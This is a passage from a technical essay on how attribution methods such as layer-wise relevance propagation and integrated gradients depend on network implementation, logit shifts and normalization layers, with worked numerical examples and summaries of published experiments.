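| Equal splitting, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
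| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, either grouping | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out removes one input, here by setting it to zero, and records how much the output falls. It uses only outputs, so the grouping cannot affect its scores. Those scores add up to 72, though, so they don't divide the output among the inputs. Integrated gradients does, and it gives x₁ a score of 8. The gradient for x₁ at a fraction t of the way from zero to the input is 12t², which averages 4, and this average is multiplied by x₁ = 2.

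You et al. then tested the effect on a network trained to classify handwritten MNIST digits, which reached 85% accuracy. The network used linear attention, which has no softmax, so it can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same result, where Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. Two versions of the network shared all their weights and differed only in this order. Their pixel scores had a correlation of 0.79 under AttnLRP and 1 under integrated gradients and leave-one-out. Standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the effect matters in ordinary transformers.

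Under some rules, the scores for a sum depend on how its terms are grouped. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, present software that assigns LRP rules to elementary operations instead of whole layers, so it can handle new architectures without custom code. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. For a sum a + b, they describe dividing relevance between a and b in proportion to their absolute values.

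Under this rule, the scores for the terms of 3 − 2 + 1, which equals 2, depend on how the terms are grouped. Grouped as (3 − 2) + 1, the sum has two parts of size 1, and the terms get 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Grouped as 3 + (−2 + 1), they get 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Dividing in proportion to the signed values gives 3, −2 and 1 under either grouping, but those shares can become very large when the terms nearly cancel. Moving from layers to elementary operations makes LRP easier to apply, but the scores still depend on how the software breaks up the function.

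### Folding batch normalization into its neighbour

The case that researchers have studied longest is batch normalization, a common operation in image networks. During training, it normalizes each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. After training, it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, followed by a learned gain g and shift β:

y = g(z − μ)/σ + β

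All four numbers are now constants, so if the layer before computes z = w · x + b, one linear layer can do the work of both:

w′ = gw/σ and b′ = g(b − μ)/σ + β

LayerNorm and RMSNorm do not allow this for the whole operation, because they compute their statistics afresh for each input.

Early applications of LRP ignored batch normalization when passing relevance back, which can give scores the wrong sign. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to z = 10, and the normalization has mean 12, standard deviation 1, gain −1 and no shift. Then y = −(10 − 12) = 2. If y has a relevance of 2, skipping the normalization gives the inputs scores of 1.2 and 0.8, even though raising either contribution would lower y. If the normalization is merged into the layer that computes z, the inputs contribute −6 and −4 to y and the bias contributes 12, so the basic rule gives the inputs scores of −6 and −4.

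*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) compared merging with skipping on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. For a convolutional network with 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, merging gave heat maps that separated the object from the background more clearly. The difference was small for a convolutional network on MNIST, and fully connected networks with batch normalization gave unusable maps with either method. The team judged the maps by eye, based on what a person would expect to see highlighted, so the study doesn't establish that merging described the networks more accurately.

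Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, using four image classifiers and photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. To measure faithfulness, they blurred regions of each image in order of relevance and recorded how far the class score fell, so higher numbers mean more faithful explanations. The table gives their results for two standard sets of LRP rules. EpsilonPlus uses the z⁺-rule in convolutional layers, while Alpha2-Beta1 also counts negative contributions, with half the weight of positive ones.

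| Network | EpsilonPlus, original | EpsilonPlus, merged | Alpha2-Beta1, original | Alpha2-Beta1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

DenseNet-121 gained the most from merging. It places a relu between each normalization and the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first had to swap the normalization and the relu, using a relu with an adjusted threshold. Merging also reduced the sensitivity of its EpsilonPlus scores to small changes in the image from 0.63 to 0.19. But with Alpha2-Beta1, merging made the EfficientNet scores clearly worse, which Pahde and colleagues attribute to those rules being a poor fit for EfficientNet. Merging removes one source of arbitrariness for any rules, but whether it also improves the scores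 depends on the rules and the network.

Merging is now routine. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit, a widely used LRP library. Its documentation describes "canonizers", which temporarily put a model into a canonical form to mitigate the lack of implementation invariance. In a recent example, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, the researchers used canonizers to merge batch normalization into the preceding convolutions before applying three sets of LRP rules.

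### Relevance for pixels that cannot matter

Batch normalization affects LRP scores by accident, but someone can also rewrite a network deliberately to control them. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes a test in which the correct score for much of the input is known to be zero. Four photographs are arranged in a grid, and each has its own classification head with no connection to the other three, so a pixel in one photograph can't affect the class score for another. LRP with the z⁺-rule in most convolutional layers passed this test almost perfectly.

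They then inserted a linear layer before the first classification layer. It passed on the features of the connected photograph and added two units. One held the sum of the features from the disconnected photographs, and the other held the negative of that sum. Both fed into the next layer with the same weight, so their contributions cancelled and the network's function didn't change. But the z⁺-rule assigned nearly all the relevance to the disconnected photographs.

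Suppose the connected photograph contributes 4 to a unit and the new units contribute 100 and −100, so the total is still 4. The z⁺-rule discards the −100 and divides the relevance of 4 in the ratio 4 to 100, which gives the connected photograph 0.15 and the new units together 3.85. The basic rule assigns 4, 100 and −100, and the scores of 100 and −100 cancel when they reach the same pixels.

Merging adjacent linear layers would undo this particular rewriting, but not a version with relus in the added layer. Image features are usually non-negative at this point because they have already passed through a relu, so another relu leaves them unchanged. Both new units could then hold the positive sum, with opposite outgoing weights. To remove them, a canonical form would also have to detect duplicate units whose effects cancel.

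Nobody has reported a network that learned such a layer in ordinary training, so Rao and colleagues' result shows only what is possible. It still matters when the person supplying the network has a reason to mislead. It also complicates the case for the z⁺-rule, which produced some of the best-localized maps in the same study. When the researchers used the γ-rule with γ at 0.01 or less, so that negative contributions counted almost fully, localization at the input was poor. They suggest that the z⁺-rule does well because it keeps the signs of the scores from the last layers, though this means ignoring part of the computation.

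### Moving the zero point of the inputs

Integrated gradients passes every test so far, because it depends only on the function and a baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, found a different way to change its scores. They added a constant vector m to every input and replaced the first layer's bias b with b − w · m. The first layer then computes

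w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

so everything after it is unchanged. In their main experiment, a network classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a second network with the corrected bias received the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The two made identical predictions.

At x = 1, the toy network 3 · relu(2x) has an output of 6, a gradient of 6, and a gradient times input of 6. If we shift the input by −1 and correct the bias to compensate, the input becomes 0 and the network becomes 3 · relu(2x + 2). The output and gradient are still 6, but gradient times input is now 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also falls from 6 to 0, because the input now equals the baseline.

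In MNIST, the first encoding gives the black background the value 0 and white strokes the value 1, so gradient times input can give nonzero scores only to the strokes. In the second encoding, the background is −1 and fully white strokes are 0, so only the background and the grey edges of the strokes can get nonzero scores. Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients gave the same heat maps for both networks, while gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and LRP gave different ones.

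This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs for the same list of numbers and agree only after the input is shifted. The symmetry holds when the network and its input encoding change together, and the baseline is part of that encoding. An all-zero baseline is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the two calculations compare the digit with different images. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline in both encodings, integrated gradients gave identical maps. In the toy network, shifting the baseline from 0 to −1 along with the input restores the score of 6.

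*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists affine scale invariance as an axiom. If we shift or stretch the input and the baseline together and adjust the model to match, the attributions should not change. For example, converting a model's temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius should leave the attributions the same, as long as the baseline is converted too, such as from 32 °F to 0 °C. Plain gradients fail this test because the output changes 1.8 times as much per degree Celsius as per degree Fahrenheit, although shifts alone don't affect them.

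Implementation invariance holds only within one explanation set-up, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* adds that changing the set-up is meant to change the attributions. It is hard to decide what counts as the same set-up, because when the input encoding changes, the baseline cannot keep both its numbers and the image they represent.

A shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, and then a rule such as "use the lowest pixel value everywhere" no longer finds the right baseline. Kindermans and colleagues used this to make a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They chose the shift m so that the gradient times the shifted input would equal the drawing, then limited m to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared for gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. Shifting the original baseline by m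 would have removed the cat, but someone who receives only the network and the processed data might not know m. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method unaffected, because it computes its reference point from how the data vary and so adjusts to any constant shift.

LRP uses an implicit baseline, although it has no setting for one, and changing that baseline changes which evidence gets credit in the map. Kindermans and colleagues describe LRP's basic rule as an expansion around zero, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* classes both LRP and gradient times input as implicit-baseline methods. LRP compares against its baseline at every layer, so the zero point of each hidden layer matters as well as that of the input. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a version of LRP for vision transformers, cites evidence that existing rules correspond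 to baselines that disregard either the weights or the features of the example.

### Explaining a function or a computation

Supporters of LRP can reply that it was never meant to describe only the function. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents propagation methods' use of a model's internal structure as a strength, and Pahde and colleagues write that these methods take a "message-passing point of view" that depends on structure by design. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, and accurate accounts of those steps should differ too.

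This is a reasonable answer when the question is how a particular network reached its output, but it does not cover all the cases above. The network does not learn the order in which software multiplies Q, K and V, and programmers may choose that order for speed. In (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets twice as much relevance as the 2 only because of the convention of splitting relevance equally at each step. In Rao and colleagues' modified network, the z⁺-rule also misdescribes the computation, because it includes only one of two cancelling signals.

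Relevance scores still depend on the computational graph even when the method has a better mathematical foundation. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives relevance propagation from an optimization principle that has a unique solution for a given graph, but a different graph for the same function poses a different problem.

A stronger practical defence of LRP is that it can describe a given network better than methods that satisfy the axiom. You et al. compared several methods on BERT, a language model, using SST, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment. Integrated gradients scores had a correlation of −0.05 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention proportions as constants and sends relevance only through the values, had the highest correlation, at 0.52. On longer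 film reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26 for the two LRP variants and 0.00 for integrated gradients. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, because deleting a word can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Even so, these results are no reason to think that passing the invariance test makes a method accurate.

Good test results don't show that LRP's scores are valid either. Nishankar and colleagues extended earlier attention rules to five vision transformers that contain operations without an established rule, using raw gradients for those operations. The total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times over, so the scores no longer added up to the output. The heat maps still located objects well, because that test depends on where the highest scores are, not on the sum of all scores.

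You et al. suggest extending the remedy for batch normalization to attention by treating a larger block as one operation, instead of splitting relevance at each multiplication inside it. For x₁x₂x₃, splitting relevance equally among all three factors would give each factor 8, whatever the order of multiplication. They have not worked out such a rule for a full attention block, where it would also have to account for the softmax.

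## Why can the same probabilities come with different logit attributions?

Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, but attributions for a classifier or language model can explain either its logits or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so two networks can have identical probabilities but different logits. Their attribution scores for a logit can then differ, even if the scores are plain gradients.

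### Adding the same function to every logit

The number added to the logits can depend on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. If f_i(x) is the original logit for class i, its gradient changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. The training loss for an example of class i is minus the log-probability of that class:

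ℓ_i = −f_i + log Σ_j e^(f_j)

The cross-entropy loss for class i has gradient −∇f_i + Σ_j p_j ∇f_j, where f_j is the logit of class j and p_j is its probability. Adding the same function g to every logit adds −∇g + Σ_j p_j ∇g to this gradient. The probabilities sum to one, so the two terms cancel and the loss gradient stays the same.

Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If g = −f_1, the logit for class 1 and its gradient are zero for every input, but the network classifies as before. If g = h − f_1, the logit for class 1 becomes h, which can be any function. The resulting differences in logit attributions don't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks' logits are different functions. But someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a dog usually wants to know about the classification, which depends only on the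 probabilities.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They ran Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map from the gradients of a class score at a convolutional layer. On a photograph of a soccer ball, the map for the original network's logit highlighted the ball, while the map for the altered network's logit highlighted the top-left corner. The altered network's maps also highlighted that corner for the maze logit on the same photograph, and again on a photograph of a dog. The alteration did not change maps computed from the probabilities.

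These are a few hand-picked images, but the algebra guarantees that the probability maps stay the same for every image, so comparing the two networks' predictions can't reveal the alteration. Further training on the same loss doesn't remove it either, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so has zero gradient with respect to it.

### Reversing the ranking of two components

In a transformer, adding one vector u to every column of the unembedding shifts all the logits equally without adding any connections. If a component's output is c and the column for token v is w_v, the component's score for that token changes from c · w_v to c · w_v + c · u. The extra term is the same for every token but differs between components.

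Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the final normalization factor is fixed at 1. Component A outputs (1, 0) and component B outputs (0, 1). The unembedding columns are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and we add u = (−3, 4) to each.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits, original | 2 | 1 | 0 |
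| A, shifted | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| B, shifted | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Logits, shifted | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both versions give the three tokens the same probabilities. In the original, A scores 2 for token 1 and B scores 0. In the shifted copy, A scores −1 and B scores 4. In both versions, the score for token 1 minus the score for token 2 is 2 for A and −1 for B.

In a real model, u can do much more than swap two components' scores. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and its residual stream has 768 coordinates. If the 156 outputs at one position are linearly independent, we can choose a u that gives them any scores we want for one token on one prompt, although GPT-2 would first need an unembedding stored separately from its token embedding. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked the symmetry numerically by combining such shifts with changes of the hidden coordinates in 100 random ways.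 No probability moved by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴ over 1,000 hidden states.

### Three targets that ignore the shift

We can avoid the problem by explaining a different number. Call the number that a method explains its target. A target is unaffected by shifts if its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero everywhere, because raising every logit by a small amount changes the target by that amount times the sum. Three common targets for token 1 meet this condition:

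- the logit difference, z₁ − z₂
- the centred logit, z₁ minus the mean logit over the vocabulary
- the log-probability, log p₁ = z₁ − log Σ_j e^(z_j)

All three depend only on the probabilities. The logit difference, for example, equals log(p₁/p₂). *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits. Anyone can therefore compute a model's centred logits from its log-probabilities alone.

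For each target, the dot product of a component's logit contributions with the target's gradient is the component's contribution to token 1's logit minus a weighted average of its contributions to the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary. The logit difference puts all the weight on one other token, the centred logit weights every token equally, and the log-probability weights each token by its probability.

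For A and B alone, the three targets give scores of 2 and −1, 1.33 and −0.33, and 0.67 and −0.24. The sizes differ, but A comes first each time. Now add a component C that contributes (0, 0, −6), so that the logits are (2, 1, −6) and the probabilities are about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002:

| Target | Gradient for the three logits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ − z₂ | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
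| z₁ − z₃ | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| z₁ − mean | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2 |
| log p₁ | (1 − p₁, −p₂, −p₃) = (0.269, −0.269, −0.0002) | 0.54 | −0.27 | 0.001 |

C ranks first under two of these targets and has almost no effect under the other two. No shift of the unembedding can change any entry in the table, so invariance gives us no reason to prefer one row over another. The choice depends on the question we are asking, since C is irrelevant to why the model prefers token 1 to token 2 but is the main reason it prefers token 1 to token 3.

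A logit difference works best when the question has two natural answers. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) studies whether Gemma-2 names an instrument or an attribute after the word "with". It scores each head by how much the head's output raises the logits of one kind of word relative to the other. When there is no obvious second answer, the researcher has to choose one, and the table shows how much that choice can change the attributions.

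The centred logit doesn't require us to choose an alternative token, but it counts every token equally, including thousands that could never come next. We can build it into the weights by subtracting the mean column of the unembedding from every column. Both versions of the toy network then give A scores of (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) and B scores of (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33). The centred unembedding is a canonical form for the shift symmetry. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* recommends centring because components that add the same amount to every logit can be misleading.

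Centring the logits hides any effect a component has on all of them equally. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) both centre the logits before measuring how later layers compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. The 2024 paper notes that this makes it impossible to measure compensation that raises every logit by the same amount. Such compensation doesn't change the model's predictions, so the omission matters little if we want to explain those predictions.

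The log-probability is closest to what a language model is trained on, but it is not a linear function of the logits. The other two targets are linear, so the components' scores add up exactly to the target. For the log-probability, the scores come from the gradient, which describes only small changes. In the last row of the table, C scores 0.001, but removing C would lower log p₁ by 0.094 because token 3 would again take a noticeable share of the probability.

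The log-probability gradient also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Its entry for the chosen token is 1 − p₁, which is 0.001 if p₁ is 0.999. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs to training examples, notes that this can suppress the signal from confidently predicted tokens and considers the log-odds, log(p₁/(1 − p₁)), as an alternative. The log-odds is also shift-invariant, and its gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − p₁. The two gradients therefore rank components identically on a single prompt, but averaging over many prompts gives confident predictions more weight under the log-odds.

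The choice of target also affects input scores. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for a language model has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies several things, including whether it explains a logit, a probability or a loss. Even two shift-invariant targets, the probability p and the log-probability log p, can give different rankings of the input tokens. At any one input, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so plain gradients give the same ranking for both. But integrated gradients averages gradients along a path where p changes, so its rankings for the two targets can differ.

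Benchmarks offer some evidence for the logit difference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained an attribution method with three different targets and found that the logit difference generally did best on both of its quality measures. However, the method's default evaluation also uses logit differences, which may favour that target.

### Which target do attribution graphs use?

Attribution graphs are now a common way to trace a language model's prediction back through its layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features at a time. They also hold the attention proportions and normalization denominators fixed at their values for the prompt, so that the direct effect of one feature on a later feature or logit is linear. Each direct effect becomes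 an edge in the graph.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this algorithm to study Qwen-3 models, with the centred logit as the target. For a logit node, the algorithm starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. Adding u to every unembedding vector shifts both the token's vector and the mean by u, so their difference stays the same, and so does the graph.

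A graph usually contains several logits. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. When Ameisen and colleagues remove unimportant nodes from a graph, they weight each logit by its token's probability. A feature that raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally, perhaps because it detects that an adjective should come next, has strong edges to all of them. It helps explain why the model chose an adjective but not why it chose "big" over "large". To study that choice, users can give *circuit-tracer* a difference of logits as the target.

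*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces a logit back to heads and MLPs without passing through the final softmax. The paper acknowledges that this misses mechanisms that suppress an answer, such as the heads that lower the correct name's logit in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It leaves attributing probabilities to future work.

### Does training settle the shift?

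A defender of raw logits can reply that nobody adds arbitrary functions to the logits in ordinary training, and that logit gradients from ordinary image classifiers often do highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret took this seriously and proposed an explanation. The logits of a classifier can also define a probability distribution over images and classes together:

p(x, i) = e^(f_i(x)) / Z

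where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. This distribution gives the usual softmax probabilities for a class once we know the image, but it also says how likely each image is. Adding g to every logit changes how likely the images are without changing the classification. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of the log-density of images of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that logit gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

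They tested it with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with a score-matching term, which brings the implicit density closer to the data. Another had a term that pushes the density away from the data, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To judge the densities, they used each network's logit gradients to generate images that raised the intended class's logit, then counted how many a separately trained classifier assigned to that class.

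| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant and measured the remaining accuracy. Maps from the two networks with better densities preserved the most accuracy, and maps from the network with the worst density preserved the least. This held even when they used all the maps to explain the ordinary network, so its own gradients identified its unimportant pixels less well than gradients from two other networks.

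The results fit the hypothesis, but they don't isolate the effect of the shift. The extra training terms changed the networks' accuracy, so they changed the probabilities as well as g. A cleaner test would hold every probability fixed and vary only g. The gradient penalty gave the best generated images even though it doesn't directly train the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why. They also don't know why ordinary training should produce a good density. They advise avoiding logit gradients where possible and, in tests that delete pixels, measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the logit.

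Loss gradients can also change a great deal while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss. This addition alters the predictions slightly, whereas adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged.

In a language model's unembedding, the gradient of the loss on one example for column w_v is (p_v − 1)h for the correct token and p_v h for every other token. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent never moves the mean column from its random starting value. The optimizer Adam scales each weight's step separately, so the steps need not cancel and the mean can drift. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, which pulls the mean towards zero. The shift in a trained model therefore depends on the starting values and the optimizer, which don't describe how the model uses its input.

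In GPT-2, ordinary training produced a logit shift large enough to ruin some explanations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the model's raw logit for the target token is around −100. LRP scores add up to that logit, so they mostly divide up this offset. On 300 sentences, the total relevance was negative in 99.5% of cases, and AttnLRP's maps passed a faithfulness test only 6% of the time, compared with about half by chance. The paper therefore uses the centred logit, or a logit difference when the target token has a natural alternative.

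Some training methods control the shift. One, called z-loss, penalizes the squared distance between log Σ_j e^(z_j) and a chosen constant. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that adding *a* to every logit raises this logarithm by exactly *a*, so the penalty responds to the shift. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) goes further and centres the unembedding during training, which makes the raw and centred logits the same. In small-scale experiments, this kept training more stable than z-loss or weight decay did. Both methods are meant to stop the logits from growing out of control, so neither gives a reason to think that its shift is the right one for explanations.

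### The same shift inside attention

Attention scores also go through a softmax, so attention depends only on the differences between one query's scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores therefore leaves its attention weights unchanged, and this constant can differ between queries and between heads.

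This is why the key bias is redundant in models without rotary embeddings, as *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) and *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) both derive. The query bias b_Q does matter, because it adds b_Q · yW_K to the score for a position with input y, and this amount varies with y.

With rotary embeddings, part of the key bias can still be nearly redundant. Rotary embeddings rotate some pairs of coordinates so slowly that they hardly move over a short prompt, so the bias in those pairs adds almost the same amount to all of a query's attention scores. Of the 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the five Qwen2.5 models have both rotary embeddings and key biases, and the other 13 have no biases at all.

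This affects a recent extension of attribution graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits each attention score into products of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and errors, and lists the terms by size. Suppose a query has scores of 6, 5 and 4 for three positions, and each score includes 5 from a query feature multiplied by the key-side bias. That 5 is the largest term at every position, but removing it from all three scores would leave the attention proportions unchanged.

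Some bias terms do affect the attention probabilities. On a prompt about an aunt called Mary Sue, Kamath and colleagues found that the query-side bias interacted with name features on the key side, which suggests that the heads have a general tendency to attend to names. This term differs between key positions, so softmax does not cancel it.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a score does not directly explain the attention pattern, because attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others. Their method gives the terms for every position, but finding the important negative ones takes manual inspection. Subtracting each term's mean over positions would remove the common shift, and so would comparing two positions or explaining the logarithm of one attention proportion. These correspond to the three targets for logits and can give different results for the same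 reason. For instance, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which contributes little to their output. For such a head, explaining the log-proportion would mostly compare a position with the first token, while subtracting the mean would compare it equally with every position in the prompt.

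## How should a score pass through layer normalization?

The final residual stream passes through a normalization layer before the unembedding, so a method that divides a logit among components has to account for that layer. The learned gain and bias cause little difficulty, because absorbing them into the next matrix doesn't change a score that covers the whole path from the stream to the logit.

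The division by the vector's size is harder to handle. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that it is not a linear operation, so no fixed matrix can absorb it. Researchers either freeze the divisor, treating its value on the current input as a constant, or differentiate through it. The two conventions give different scores for the same network with the same weights, so picking a canonical form doesn't settle which to use. The scores differ because rescaling the layer's input also rescales the divisor. If the input doubles, so does the divisor, and the normalized vector stays the same.

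### One logit, two components

Suppose the final stream is x = (3, 4). Component a wrote (3, 0) and component b wrote (0, 4). The normalization is RMSNorm with gains of 1 and no stabilizing constant ε, and the unembedding column for the token is (1, 0). The root mean square of x is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.536, so the logit is 3/3.536 ≈ 0.849.

We get the frozen scores by dividing each contribution by 3.536 and taking its dot product with (1, 0). We get the differentiated scores by taking each contribution's dot product with the gradient of the logit, (0.181, −0.136). We can also delete a component, recompute the divisor and record how far the logit falls.

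| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Differentiated score | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit after deletion | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

Component b adds nothing in the direction that the unembedding reads. It only increases the stream's norm, which shrinks a's contribution after normalization. Without b, the stream is (3, 0), its root mean square is 2.121, and the logit rises by 0.566 to 1.414.

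The frozen scores are right for explaining how the logit is made up at the stream's actual size, and a contributed all of it. The differentiated scores are right for small changes. For example, strengthening b by 1% lowers the logit by about 0.0054, which is 1% of 0.543. Neither convention reproduces the last row, which gives the logit with a component removed. The frozen score is exact for a but misses b's effect, while the differentiated score is close for b but too small for a.

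### Why the differentiated scores cancel

Write the logit as z(x) = w · x / r(x), where w is the unembedding column and r(x) is the root mean square of x. For any positive t, both w · x and r(x) grow by a factor of t when we replace x with tx, so

z(tx) = z(x)

The left side doesn't change with t, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at t = 1 is x · ∇z(x). The stream is the sum of the components' contributions c_i, and therefore

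Σ c_i · ∇z(x) = x · ∇z(x) = 0

With the divisor frozen at r, the scores are w · c_i / r, and they add up to w · x / r, the logit. Working out the gradient shows how the two kinds of score are related:

differentiated score = frozen score − z · (c_i · x)/(x · x)

The fraction is the component's share of the stream's squared length, and the shares add up to one. In the example they are 9/25 for a and 16/25 for b. Differentiating therefore subtracts the whole logit, divided among the components according to these shares.

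This makes differentiated scores especially sensitive to the choice of logit target. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, mostly because of an offset that softmax cancels. For any token with such a logit, a component with 5% of the squared length has about 5 added to its score, regardless of what the component wrote. Using a logit difference as the target removes the shared offset from z, which removes most of this effect.

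The same proof works for LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean is linear. The learned bias adds a constant to the logit. This constant doesn't come from any component, so the frozen scores sum to the logit minus the constant.

Real normalization layers add ε to the variance, so the cancellation is not quite complete. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient times input keeps only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of its total when it passes back through LayerNorm. With ε = 10⁻⁵, that is about 0.001% if the variance is 1, and 9% if the variance is 10⁻⁴. The paper calls this effect "relevance collapse". In a model like BERT, where the normalized vector becomes the new stream, the collapse happens at every normalization layer. In models that normalize before each block, part of the stream bypasses the normalization. The zero sum then holds for the final stream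 and for an intermediate stream's effect through any single block, but not for the intermediate stream's total effect on the output.

Integrated gradients restores the sum, but the individual scores then depend on ε. On a straight line from an all-zero baseline stream to x, the normalized vector is the same almost all the way, so nearly all of the change in the logit happens where the stream is small enough for ε to matter. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a gets 4.49 and b gets −3.65, which add up to 0.849. With ε = 10⁻⁶, they get 5.12 and −4.27, although the logit hardly changes.

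The zero sum also means the gradient is perpendicular to the stream. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, had to work around this when testing whether one direction in a language model's activations carried a concept. The test removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. That part is zero if the direction is the exact gradient of the concept's logit, so Mazaheri computed the direction without the normalization's derivative.

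### What freezing leaves out

Ali and colleagues addressed this by freezing the divisor and the attention proportions. In code, this means stopping gradients through both quantities, then computing ordinary gradient times input. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same two quantities, so the edges into each feature in their attribution graphs sum exactly to the feature's input before its activation threshold.

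The drawback is that a component like b has no edge to the logit. Real examples are the "confidence neurons" that Baroni and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but push all the logits up or down by about the same amount, so their frozen scores for a logit difference are close to zero. They work mainly by changing the size of the stream, which makes the model more or less confident. Replacing the activation of any of the top three with its average value raised the model's loss, but had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

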